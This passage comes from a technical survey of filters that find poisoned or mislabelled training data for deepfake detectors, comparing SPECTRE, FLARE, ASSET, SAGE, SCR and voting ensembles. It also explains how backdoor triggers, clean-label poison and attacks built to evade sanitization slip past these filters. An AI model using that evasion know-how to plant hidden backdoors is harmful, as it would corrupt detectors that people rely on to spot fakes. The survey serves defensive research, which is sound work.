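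The poison adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 25 \approx 1.2$ to the variance in its direction, and the camera adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 36 \approx 3.2$ in its own, so the top direction is almost exactly the camera's. Along it, the camera images lie about 5.4 from the class mean, the poisoned samples about 0.9 and the ordinary images 0.6. Removing the 75 samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, removes camera images and practically no poison. The poisoned share of the class rises from 5% to 5.4%.

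If the 100 camera images were replaced with ordinary ones, the same filter would remove nearly all 50 poisoned samples. With the camera images present, a second round of filtering would also find them, because too few camera images would remain to dominate the variance. But the two rounds together would remove about 100 legitimate images, three quarters of them from that one camera. A defender who did not know which samples were poisoned would have no clear reason to stop after two rounds.

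K-means fails in the same way. Splitting off a group reduces the squared distances by the variance that the group adds. The camera images add the most, so the best split separates them. They make up 10% of the class, so the size test would treat them as suspicious.

### Whitening the features

SPECTRE, from Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, is designed for poison hidden in a direction of low variance. It first projects the features onto their top $k$ directions, choosing $k$ automatically. It then estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean samples with a robust method, meaning one that a small share of bad samples cannot distort much. Next it whitens the projected features $\bar h_i$:

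$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar h_i - \hat\mu)$$

After this step, the clean data should have a variance of 1 in every direction, so any direction with more variance is suspicious. The score combines these directions:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0$, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by $k$. With a very large $\alpha$, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$.

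Their tests on CIFAR-10 confirm that both extremes can fail. Of 250 poisoned images, each carrying one of two triggers, 69 remained after filtering with $\alpha = 0$, 97 with only the top direction and 30 with $\alpha = 4$. The robust estimate also mattered. In a test with 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE found 124, compared with 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance and none without whitening.

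Hayase and colleagues also compared SPECTRE with the two older filters. With 500 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack success rate after filtering and retraining was 0.4% for spectral signatures, 82% for clustering and 0% for SPECTRE. With 250 images, the rates were 88%, 90% and 0.1%. Tran and colleagues got much better results from spectral signatures with 250 images on the same dataset and a similar network, so the method's performance seems to depend heavily on the trigger and other details of the experiment.

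In the camera example, whitening works only if the covariance estimate includes the camera images as clean data. The poison's direction then stands out instead of theirs. But a robust method cannot determine which of the two unusual groups is legitimate. If it excludes the camera images as contamination and keeps the poison, whitening makes the camera images stand out even more.

The table gives the expected number of samples that each filter removes in the example. The two-cluster filter removes the smaller cluster, and each of the others removes the 75 highest-scoring samples per round.

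| Filter | Poison removed (of 50) | Camera images removed (of 100) | Other legitimate images removed (of 850) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, one round | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures, two rounds | 50 | about 75 | about 25 |
| Two clusters | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, only the two shifted directions | 37 | 38 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, 1,024 directions | 5 | 9 | 61 |
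| Whitening, camera images treated as clean | 50 | 3 | 22 |
| Whitening, camera images treated as contamination | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures after subtracting each camera's mean | 50 | 2 | 23 |

The Mahalanobis distance does fairly well in two dimensions but hardly better than chance in 1,024, because random variation in the other 1,022 directions hides both shifts. Even that result assumes the covariance is known. With 1,000 samples and 1,024 features, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so a developer would have to reduce the number of dimensions first.

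The last row uses the provenance record. Subtracting each camera's mean removes the shift caused by the camera and leaves the shift caused by the poison, provided the poisoned images are mixed with ordinary ones. Subtracting each contributor's mean could hide an attack, because if all of a contributor's files are poisoned, the subtraction removes the shift that would reveal the poisoning. The developer should therefore group images by technical properties such as camera and codec, and compare contributors separately.

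### Comparisons from 2026

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two filters that don't need verified samples, SPECTRE and FLARE, against twelve backdoor attacks. FLARE combines unusual activations from all layers of the network, splits the samples into two clusters and flags the more stable one. The team gave SPECTRE a considerable advantage by supplying the poisoned class and the number of poisoned samples.

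On CIFAR-10, seven of the attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, which is 9 to 10% of the target class. SPECTRE found 83 to 100% of this poison and removed at most 0.2% of the legitimate images. Across all twelve attacks, FLARE on average found 41% of the poison and removed 10% of the legitimate images, but its results ranged from complete success to complete failure.

SPECTRE's average fell to 66% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, partly because of the set-up. These datasets have only 500 images per class, and in several attacks the poisoned images outnumbered the legitimate ones in the target class. In one attack, 1,000 poisoned images carried the label of a class with 500 legitimate images. SPECTRE found 50.8% of the poison, whereas picking images from that class at random would have found about 67%. Judging by the published false positive rate, SPECTRE removed nearly all the legitimate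 images in the class, presumably because they were the unusual minority. A deepfake detector's training data has only two large classes, so poison is less likely to become the majority, and the CIFAR-10 results are the better guide on this point.

Han and colleagues found much weaker results on CIFAR-10 with four clean-label backdoors that poisoned 10% of one class.

| Attack | ASR without a filter | Clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | Accuracy after FLARE |
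|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 54% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 55% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 49% |

Clustering had no real effect on three of the four attacks. FLARE stopped all of them, but accuracy on clean images fell from about 95% to roughly half after filtering, so the cleaned data was of little use. The "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison instead of picking them at random, which may explain why they are harder to filter. Both 2026 papers propose methods that use verified samples and report better results for those methods.

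### Why deepfake data is harder

These experiments used photographs of objects and traffic signs, handwritten digits, film reviews and similar data, but no deepfakes. It is unclear whether anyone has tested these filters on the training set of a deepfake detector.

It is likely to be worse, because both classes are mixtures. The "fake" class mixes generators, each of which may form its own cluster. In a dataset like DF40, with 40 methods of equal size, each method makes up 2.5% of the fakes, so a filter that looks for a cluster of less than 10% could mistake any of the 40 for poison. The "real" class mixes cameras, codecs and websites, and the files from one site may form a cluster if they have all gone through the same compression.

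Chen and colleagues argue that natural subgroups should be less distinct than poison in a network's features, because training does not require the network to learn the differences between samples that share a label. Their experiment with merged digits and Tran and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs support this. But the argument is weaker for deepfake detectors. Even after training on fakes from three methods, Cao and Gong's detector missed nearly all fakes from a fourth, which suggests that it had learned separate traces of each method rather than a common sign of fakery. If so, fakes from different generators could remain in separate clusters.

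The signal that separates real from fake is also faint compared with differences in identity, pose, lighting and background. A fake labelled "real" may be an ordinary face in most of the 1,024 numbers, so an outlier score would miss it. If a new generator's fakes resemble real faces, most of their neighbours will be real, so deep k-NN, which relies on label agreement, would remove them even when they are correctly labelled. Those fakes may be the most useful examples for training the detector.

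Reviewers should investigate a flagged group before deleting it. Chen and colleagues recommend displaying a cluster as a grid of small pictures and averaging its images, which exposed both the mislabeled digits and the trigger in their data. For deepfakes, the provenance record will often be more informative. If the flagged files all come from one known camera, the explanation is probably harmless. A group of files that come from one new account but share no technical property deserves a closer look.

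### Which features to use

The suspect detector's own features are the natural choice for finding a backdoor. Training enlarges the trigger's effect on these features because the trigger predicts the label so well. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison from raw pixels, and Chen and colleagues found that trained features worked far better than raw pixels in their experiment.

The detector's own features can be misleading when screening for wrong labels. A network that has memorised a fake mislabelled as real may place it among the real faces, where its neighbours have the same label. Features from early in training, before much memorisation, should be safer. An independent pretrained network avoids the problem because it never learned from the suspect labels, but it may represent the difference between real and fake poorly, as frozen CLIP features did in the GenD experiments.

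An independent network may not respond to the trigger either. Mostly frozen detectors like GenD have the same limitation, because training barely changes their features and so can't strengthen the trigger's effect on them as it did in the networks that Tran and colleagues studied. A developer with such a detector could train a second, fully trainable network on the same data just for screening.

Features from the network that the attacker aimed at are best for detecting feature collision, because the poisoned image may not lie near its target in another network's features. The developer should therefore run label agreement on features from the public network behind the detector, even if other features work better for detecting backdoors.

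Comparing the detector's features with those of an independent network could also help tell poisoned images from harmless ones taken with an unusual camera. The unusual camera should stand out in both sets of features, whereas a trigger should stand out mainly in the detector's. The test is plausible but unproven. If most images from one camera are real, the detector may learn to recognise the camera as a shortcut, and this harmless group would then look like a backdoor.

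### Attacks designed to pass these filters

The filters did well in early tests against attacks that were not designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks that were designed to evade such filters and tested them against five. The five filters were based on a sample's distance to the class mean, its position along the line between the two class means, its distance to its fifth nearest neighbour, its training loss, and its distance from the main directions of the data. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

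The attacks exploit weaknesses in two kinds of filter. A nearest-neighbour filter accepts a sample that has a few others close by, so the attacker can place many poisoned samples in almost the same spot. A filter based on a class mean is harder to mislead this way, but the attacker can calculate its limit and keep every sample just inside it. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. All the older attacks the team tried failed against the same filters.

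These results are close to the worst case, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The success of the attacks also varied greatly between datasets. For two image datasets, earlier work had shown that no attack of this size could do much harm if the defender used both filters based on class means. The models were linear, so a detector that trains only a linear classifier on frozen public features is closer to this setting than one that trains every layer.

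When an attacker places samples close together, the developer can also search for dense groups of nearly identical feature vectors from files that should be unrelated. Frames from the same video will form such groups too, so this check should also compare whole videos.

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenge the assumption that poisoned samples form their own cluster. They confirm that it holds for many older backdoors. They say this is because the network learns a very strong response to the trigger and can classify the poisoned samples by the trigger alone.

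Their attack weakens both effects. Some of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the network must also use the rest of the image. The triggers in the training data are weaker than the one used later and vary between images, which scatters the poisoned samples in feature space. The passcode attack of Yuan and colleagues also includes many correctly labelled images with similar triggers. These images serve another purpose, but they might make the poison harder to separate in the same way.

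SPECTRE partly addresses this problem. Hayase and colleagues had already tested it on poison divided among two or three triggers, and it removed nearly all the poison while the older filters mostly failed. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE was again given the target class and the number of poisoned samples. It found 83% of the poison from one of Qi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 56% on Tiny ImageNet and 17% on CIFAR-100, where the poison made up about half of the target class. FLARE found 1% or less on all three datasets.

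In the CIFAR-10 test, this attack used as many correctly labelled images with the trigger as mislabelled ones, so the attacker had to alter twice as many files as for a simple backdoor. A cap on the files from each source therefore limits this attack more, even when the filter can't detect the cluster.

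## Finding poisoned samples by comparison with a small verified set

In the camera example, no filter could tell from the training set alone which of the two unusual groups was legitimate. A filter can tell them apart using a verified set, a small collection of samples whose origin and label someone has checked independently. This set shows normal variation that the attacker did not shape. If it contains genuine images from the unusual camera, the filter can treat similar images as normal, while the poisoned samples still match nothing in the set.

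### Building the set

Verified fakes are easier to obtain than verified real media. A developer who runs a generator in-house, starting from verified real faces, knows the label of every output. Inspecting a file can't prove that a camera recorded it, so for real media the developer can film volunteers, or get original files from photographers and broadcasters who can document where the footage came from. Recordings archived before modern generators existed are also useful, although they don't include footage from recent cameras.

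Both halves of the verified set should go through the same compression, resizing and face extraction as the training data. Otherwise ordinary uploads will look abnormal next to clean studio recordings. Uploading the verified files to the main platforms and downloading them again would reproduce much of this processing. The set should cover the generators, cameras, platforms and populations in the training data, since a filter may flag legitimate samples as poison if their group is missing from the set. The set should also stay secret, because an attacker who knows its contents can design poisoned samples to pass the comparison.

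### What a few bad samples do to the set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned samples into the verified sets of five existing defences. One defence, a filter that looks for unusual frequencies in images, caught 99.95% of the poison when its 100 verified samples were clean. When one of them was poisoned, it caught 3.11%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A method for repairing backdoored models was almost as fragile. Eight poisoned images in 1,000 raised the attack success rate after repair from 13% to 82%. A training method designed to resist wrong labels was less affected, losing nine percentage points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 verified labels were wrong.

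Inspection by eye does not reliably keep such samples out. The team gave 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong, but more than 86% when the labels were correct and only the content was altered. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Hidden changes may be easier to see at higher resolution than in these tiny images, but wrong labels are probably harder to spot in deepfakes, as the DF26 study suggests.

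If 1% of a training set carries a hidden trigger, a random draw of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned sample. At the inspectors' error rates, the chance would still be 61% for 100 samples that had passed inspection. Samples therefore have to be verified by where they came from rather than how they look.

Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic alternative, Meta-Sift, for developers who have no trusted source. A model trained on clean samples usually predicts poisoned ones badly, so the method looks for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. It assumes that less than half the data is poisoned. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift trains a small network alongside the classifier to give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. It trains several such pairs, applies them to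 randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the data, averages the weights and keeps the highest-weighted samples of each class.

The method of Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 that contained no poison under any of twelve attacks. They report similar results on other datasets, including PubFig, where the classes are celebrities. Larger selections were less pure. On a dataset of 39,209 road-sign images, precision against one clean-label backdoor stayed high only when the method selected up to about 2,000 images.

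Meta-Sift is good at choosing clean samples but not at finding poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it ranked lowest, they removed only 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned images. For a deepfake detector, it would also tend to select typical samples, because correctly labelled fakes from a new generator can have a high loss too. It is probably best used to suggest candidate clean samples whose origin a person then traces.

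### Models that learn only from clean samples

A one-class model learns what clean samples look like and flags those that fit badly. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs, which reconstructs unfamiliar patches less accurately. It averages the reconstruction error within each 25 by 25 pixel window of a 320 by 320 image. It then fits a normal distribution to the window errors of verified images and flags an image if its highest window error is above a chosen percentile of that distribution.

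The team tested the method on two standard photograph collections and a small dataset of military and civilian vehicle images. With a colourful patch the same size as the window, the AUC was 94 to 97%. The autoencoder needed no retraining for the vehicle images, and 99 verified images from that dataset were enough to fit the error distribution.

AutoDetect was worse at finding small patches. Its AUC was 50% for patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and shrinking the window to match raised it only to 63%. Cao and Gong's chessboard was about that size in a similar image, so AutoDetect might well miss it, although larger chessboards were the easiest patches to find. Liezenga and colleagues expect the filter to have little success against poison that isn't a patch. The filter also doesn't use labels, so it can't detect an ordinary fake labelled "real".

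Smutny (2025) trained a separate generative adversarial network (GAN) for each of the ten handwritten digits, using 1,000 clean images per digit. A GAN trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Smutny kept the discriminators as filters. The discriminator for "0" clearly separated 0s from other digits. The discriminator for "4" scored 1s and 9s higher than actual 4s, so it would have accepted 1s and 9s mislabeled as 4s.

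A one-class model of real faces could have the same problem, because a good fake resembles a real face more closely than a 9 resembles a 4. The discriminators also caught every altered image only when the alterations were strong, at 0.2 to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.2 is about 51 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 2 to 8 levels for the hidden triggers described earlier. Smutny set the threshold at the average score of clean images, which probably flags about half of them.

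### ASSET and its opposed training objectives

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, train a network to treat poisoned and clean samples differently instead of hoping that it already does. If $V$ is the verified set, $D$ the training set and $\ell$ a loss, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ell(x)$$

Training alternates between lowering the loss on a batch of verified samples from $V$ and raising it on a batch of suspect samples from $D$. Clean samples in $D$ resemble those in $V$, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in $V$, so their loss rises.

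The loss on the verified samples is the variance of the network's outputs, which can be computed without labels. For a detector with one output for "real" and one for "fake", this would be a quarter of the square of their difference, which is zero when the two outputs are equal. If the training set has labels, cross-entropy replaces the variance in the second term because it works faster.

This simple version fails when poison is very rare, because the second step then mostly raises the loss of clean samples. ASSET therefore adds an inner step, in which a small network is trained to distinguish verified from suspect samples by their features. Only the suspect samples it classifies most confidently go into the step that raises the loss. To set the final threshold, ASSET fits a normal distribution to the lower half of the losses and removes every sample whose loss is extremely unlikely under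 that distribution.

With 1,000 verified images, ASSET found 91 to 100% of the poisoned images in seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It removed 1.5% of the legitimate images on average, but 8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. In the hardest case, only 25 of 50,000 images were poisoned. ASSET found 92% of the poisoned images, while the best of seven other filters found 12%.

Pan and colleagues also tested networks with frozen pretrained layers, which makes their results more relevant to detectors such as GenD. Most older filters did worse on these networks, because frozen features do not adapt to the trigger. ASSET still found 99% and 96% of the poison in two attacks, compared with 69% and 74% for SPECTRE. However, the poison made up 20% and 5% of the training set in these attacks, which is a lot for an outsider to supply.

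An attacker who knew the method, the networks and the verified set could hide the poison much better. ASSET detected between 36% and 98% of the poison in this case, and one patch backdoor still worked 58% of the time after filtering. When the attacker did not know the network architecture, ASSET detected at least 83% of the poison, but in one of the seven attacks it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

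### SAGE and its verified poison

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, needs far fewer verified samples, but some of them must be poisoned. It compares each training sample with all the verified ones. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of sample $i$ and reference $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the reference is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that sample $i$ is poisoned is

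$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

and SAGE removes the sample if this is at least 0.5. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar references.

The features come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. At each training step, the network predicts the classes of some images from their similarity to others, using the same formula with class labels in place of $g_j$. This trains it to place images of the same class close together. SAGE then freezes both the network and $\tau$, so it fits nothing to the verified samples and can't overfit them.

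The paper gives two values of $\tau$, 13.05 and 3.53, for what appears to be the same configuration. An invented example with five references shows that it can matter which value is used.

| Reference | Similarity to the sample | Weight at $\tau = 3.53$ | Weight at $\tau = 13.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sample A | 0.8 | 40.7% | 85.7% |
| Poisoned sample B | 0.2 | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Real face from a phone | 0.6 | 20.1% | 6.3% |
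| Real face from a webcam | 0.6 | 20.1% | 6.3% |
| Correctly labelled fake | 0.5 | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| **Score** | | **0.46, keep** | **0.86, remove** |

If the developer had mistaken sample A for a clean one, the score would have been at most 0.05, and SAGE would have kept the sample at either value. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of such mistakes.

Their default set for CIFAR-10 had 22 images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. They used the same three attacks as in their deep k-NN test, each with 500 poisoned images. SAGE found 480 to 500 of the poisoned images on average and also removed about 270 to 510 legitimate images, at most 1% of the total. After filtering, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Without a filter, Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching succeeded in 75 to 100% of trials, but feature collision in only 15 to 35%.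 Accuracy fell by about five points after SAGE filtered the Gradient Matching data, an unexplained drop like the one with deep k-NN.

SAGE's results were weaker elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but that is a drop from six successes in 20 trials to two, which could be chance. After filtering, the four clean-label backdoors from the FLARE comparison still succeeded 13%, 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 92%, unlike with FLARE, but a 46% success rate is still a serious problem.

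SAGE worked much better when the verified set was balanced across classes. When Han and colleagues drew the clean references at random instead of evenly from each class, SAGE needed about five poisoned references to find a similar share of the poisoned images, and it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

Adding many more clean references could also make SAGE miss more poisoned samples. Suppose a sample has one similarity to all 20 clean references and another to both poisoned ones. SAGE removes it only if the second similarity exceeds the first by $\ln(10)/\tau$, which is 0.18 or 0.65 depending on $\tau$. With 1,000 clean references and still only two poisoned ones, the required gap would be 0.48 or 1.76. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a gap of 1.76 would almost never occur. A developer with a large verified set would have to retune $\tau$ or give the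 two groups equal total weight.

### Whether a developer can find verified poison

Han and colleagues argue that forensic work and incident response naturally turn up poisoned examples. This is plausible after an attack is discovered. If a fake with a visible trigger got past the detector, the developer could search the training set for the same pattern and use the matches as references. Finding mislabelled fakes is also fairly realistic, because tracing a file or matching it with a known fake can show that its label is wrong.

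The requirement is much harder to meet in a first screening against hidden clean-label poison. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who never made a mistake would have to examine about 200 random samples to find two poisoned ones. Inspectors with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured would have to examine about 1,400. They would also wrongly flag around 130 clean samples, so the two poisoned samples the developer needs as references would be mixed in with them.

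Developers could instead make their own poisoned references by applying published attacks to verified images. But SAGE assumes that the unknown poison resembles the known poison, so these references would mainly help against attacks similar to the ones the developer chose. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit the same assumption by making the poisoned samples more varied, but leave testing this to future work.

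### SCR and its clean references

SCR needs only clean references. It asks how much of a sample's features a mixture of verified samples can explain, then looks for something that the unexplained remainders have in common. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and compute the feature vector $h_i$ of each sample, and $h_j^r$ of each verified reference.
2. For each sample, find the mixture of references with the same label that comes closest to it. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ can't be negative and must add up to 1, and a small penalty discourages relying on very few references.
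3. Subtract the mixture to get the residual
$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r$$
4. Within each class, model the residuals as two groups, one centred on zero and the other shifted by a common vector $u$.
5. Select the classes in which this shift is unusually large compared with the other classes.
6. In those classes, measure how far each residual extends in the direction of $u$, and remove the samples that exceed a threshold calculated from the references' own residuals.

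In the camera example, if the verified set included images from the unusual camera, step 2 could reproduce the camera's shift, leaving only the poison's shift. If the verified set contained poisoned samples, step 2 could also reproduce some of the poison's shift, which would make the poison harder to detect.

The method depends on both the mixture of references and the common direction of the residuals. Using the nearest reference instead of a mixture reduced the share of poisoned samples found on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 18%. Judging residuals by length instead of direction reduced it to 70% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100.

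Yang and colleagues used 30 references per class. They tested twelve backdoors on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that SCR filtered only the attacked class.

| Dataset | Verified images | Poison found | Legitimate images removed | Estimated loss within the attacked class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 99.71% | 1.96% | about 20% |
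| CIFAR-100 | 3,000 | 99.87% | 0.43% | about 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6,000 | 99.81% | 0.23% | about 46% |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every test, including those using the attack by Qi and colleagues that had defeated FLARE and often SPECTRE. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a model trained on the original clean data. SCR removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets.

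The low overall removal rates hide a large loss of clean samples in the attacked class. The threshold should in theory remove about 1% of these samples, but the estimates in the table are 20 to 46 times that. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for clean classes that may also apply here. SCR fits the direction of $u$ to the suspect samples, so chance patterns among them can raise their scores but not those of the references. When the team skipped step 5 and filtered every class, SCR removed 47 to 63% of all legitimate images.

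### From object classes to "real" and "fake"

None of these experiments used a deepfake detector, and SCR can't work on one without changes. Step 5 subtracts the median shift of all classes from each class's shift $U_c$ and divides the difference by the median absolute deviation. The result has to exceed 10 for SCR to remove anything. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two shifts, so both are equally far from it. Shifts of 5 and 1, for example, have a median of 3 and deviations of 2, which gives scores of 1 and −1. No pair of shifts can score above 1, so SCR would never remove anything, however strong the backdoor.

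Lowering the threshold below 1 would not help, because one class would then nearly always qualify, even in clean data. If SCR lost 20 to 46% of that class's legitimate samples, as in the experiments, the developer would lose a large part of the real faces or of the fakes.

A more promising change is to divide both classes into smaller groups, such as fakes by generator and real samples by combination of camera and platform, and compare the groups' shifts. With 30 references each, the 40 methods in DF40 would need 1,200 verified fakes, which a developer could easily generate. Collecting verified references for the real groups would take much more work. An attacker could also spread the poison over many groups so that none stood out. SCR was tested only on backdoors with a single target class, and a trigger spread over dozens of groups would be closer to the multi-target setting, which the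 paper leaves for future work.

SAGE has no such step, so it can run with two classes. But it would need a different feature network, because one trained to group pictures of the same kind of object may produce similar features for two portraits of the same person even if one is fake. A developer could instead train the network to group images by generator and by camera. The clean references should then cover those groups evenly, as they covered the ten object classes in CIFAR-10.

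## Using several models to find poison or limit its effect

The filters described so far mostly assess samples using the features of a single network. A developer can instead train several models and let them vote. The developer can use their votes on the training samples to remove those whose labels most of the models disagree with. The models can also vote on the files that the finished detector has to classify, in which case the poison can stay in the training data, but each poisoned sample influences only a few votes.

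### Voting on training samples

A model trained on a wrong label may reproduce it, so each model should check only samples it did not train on. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) describes the standard procedure. The developer splits the training set into equal parts, called folds, and chooses several learning algorithms. Each algorithm trains on all the folds except one and classifies the samples in that one. This is repeated for every fold, so each sample gets one vote per algorithm. A majority filter removes a sample if more than half of its votes differ from its label, while a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

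If each of $m$ models flags a sample with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority flags it with probability

$$\sum_{j>m/2}\binom{m}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{m-j}$$

and all of them flag it with probability $p^m$. Suppose five models each flag 90% of the poisoned samples and 20% of the legitimate ones. A majority then flags 99.1% of the poison and 5.8% of the legitimate samples, while a consensus flags 59% and 0.03%. In a training set of 100,000 samples with 1% poison, the majority filter would remove 991 poisoned samples and about 5,700 legitimate ones. The consensus filter would remove 590 and 32.

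Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data is scarce and majority filters when it is plentiful. On five datasets prone to labelling errors, filtering made the final classifier significantly more accurate when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

### Errors that the models share

The figures for five models depend heavily on the models making errors independently. Suppose instead that all five tend to misclassify the same samples: a tenth of the poisoned samples, which each model flags only 10% of the time, and a tenth of the legitimate samples, which each flags 90% of the time. The other samples are easier, so each model still flags 90% of all poisoned samples and 20% of all legitimate ones.

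| Rule | Poison flagged | Legitimate samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 90% | 20% |
| Majority, independent errors | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| Consensus, independent errors | 59.0% | 0.03% |
| Majority, shared difficulties | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| Consensus, shared difficulties | 85.1% | 5.9% |

The majority vote now finds barely more poison than one model does, and the consensus filter removes almost 200 times as many legitimate samples as it would if the models' errors were independent. If all five models always made the same mistakes, both rules would perform exactly as well as a single model.

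A developer can measure how much two models' errors overlap on a verified set. If each model misclassifies 10% of the verified fakes and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of them. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model catches far fewer of the first model's errors than it would if their errors were independent.

Poison can itself cause models to make the same errors. Random folds spread it evenly, so every model's training data has the same poisoning rate. With five folds, a model that checks a triggered fake labelled "real" has trained on about 80% of the other poisoned samples and has probably learned the trigger. Models trained on four fifths of Cao and Gong's poisoned data would presumably classify triggered fakes as real, as the full detector did, and so flag none of them. Fakes from a generator whose entire output is labelled "real" would go undetected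 in the same way.

The remedy is to split the data into folds by source, so that the models used to check a contributor's files were not trained on any of them. This works if the poison came from that contributor alone. An attacker with accounts in several folds can still plant the trigger in every model.

### Probabilities and measured harm

Confident learning uses predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "fake" is the average probability of "fake" in held-out predictions for samples labelled "fake", and the threshold for "real" is calculated the same way. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "fake" and 0.95 for "real", because the models are generally more confident about real faces. A face labelled "real" then counts as a probable error if its predicted probability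 of being fake is 0.85, but a face labelled "fake" with a 0.90 probability of being real does not. The method outperformed seven other approaches on CIFAR images with artificial label errors. It is available as the open-source package cleanlab.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. An attacker can break this assumption by concentrating wrong labels on one generator. Suppose 30% of its fakes are labelled "real". An ideal model that recognises the generator gives each of that generator's images a 0.7 probability of being fake. A simple vote with a boundary at 0.5 would flag the mislabelled ones, but confident learning would flag none of them if fakes from the other generators had pushed its "fake" threshold up to 0.95.

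In rejection on negative impact, a method from spam filtering, the developer trains one model with a sample and one without it, and rejects the sample if it lowers accuracy on trusted data. Testing every sample this way would take about as many training runs as there are samples, so testing a contributor's whole batch makes more sense for a deepfake detector. The method would miss most backdoors, because they hardly change accuracy on clean files. It would detect mislabelled fakes from a generator only if the trusted data included fakes from that generator.

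### Which detectors to combine

Deepfake detectors vary more than most classifiers because different types look for different traces. A frequency-based detector examines the image's spectrum, where many generators leave regular patterns, though compression and resizing can weaken them. A blending-based detector looks for face-swap seams, which a fully generated frame may not have. A detector built on a large pretrained model uses much broader features, but may learn a dataset's subject matter along with the signs of forgery.

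This variety helps only if the developer takes each detector's weaknesses into account. Suppose two detectors each recognise 80% of a new generator's fully synthesised frames and a third, blending-based detector recognises 20%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote recognises about 70%, which is worse than either of the better two alone. Three detectors that all start from CLIP probably share many of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among detectors with independent errors.

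Poison in the "fake" class can't affect a blending-based detector, because it isn't trained on the supplied fakes. Poison in the "real" class still can, so the detector's vote is more independent if the developer trains it on verified real faces.

| Poison | Random folds | Folds by source | Different detectors trained on trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered fakes labelled "real" | Usually exposed | Usually exposed | Exposed if the detectors recognise the generator |
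| One generator's whole output labelled "real" | Missed | Exposed if it came from one source and the models generalise to it | Exposed if the detectors generalise to it |
| Fakes with a trigger, labelled "real" | Mostly missed | Exposed if they came from one source | Exposed unless the trigger also fools clean detectors |
| Real faces with a trigger, labelled "real" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Feature collision, labelled "real" | Exposed mainly by models that use the targeted network | The same | The same |

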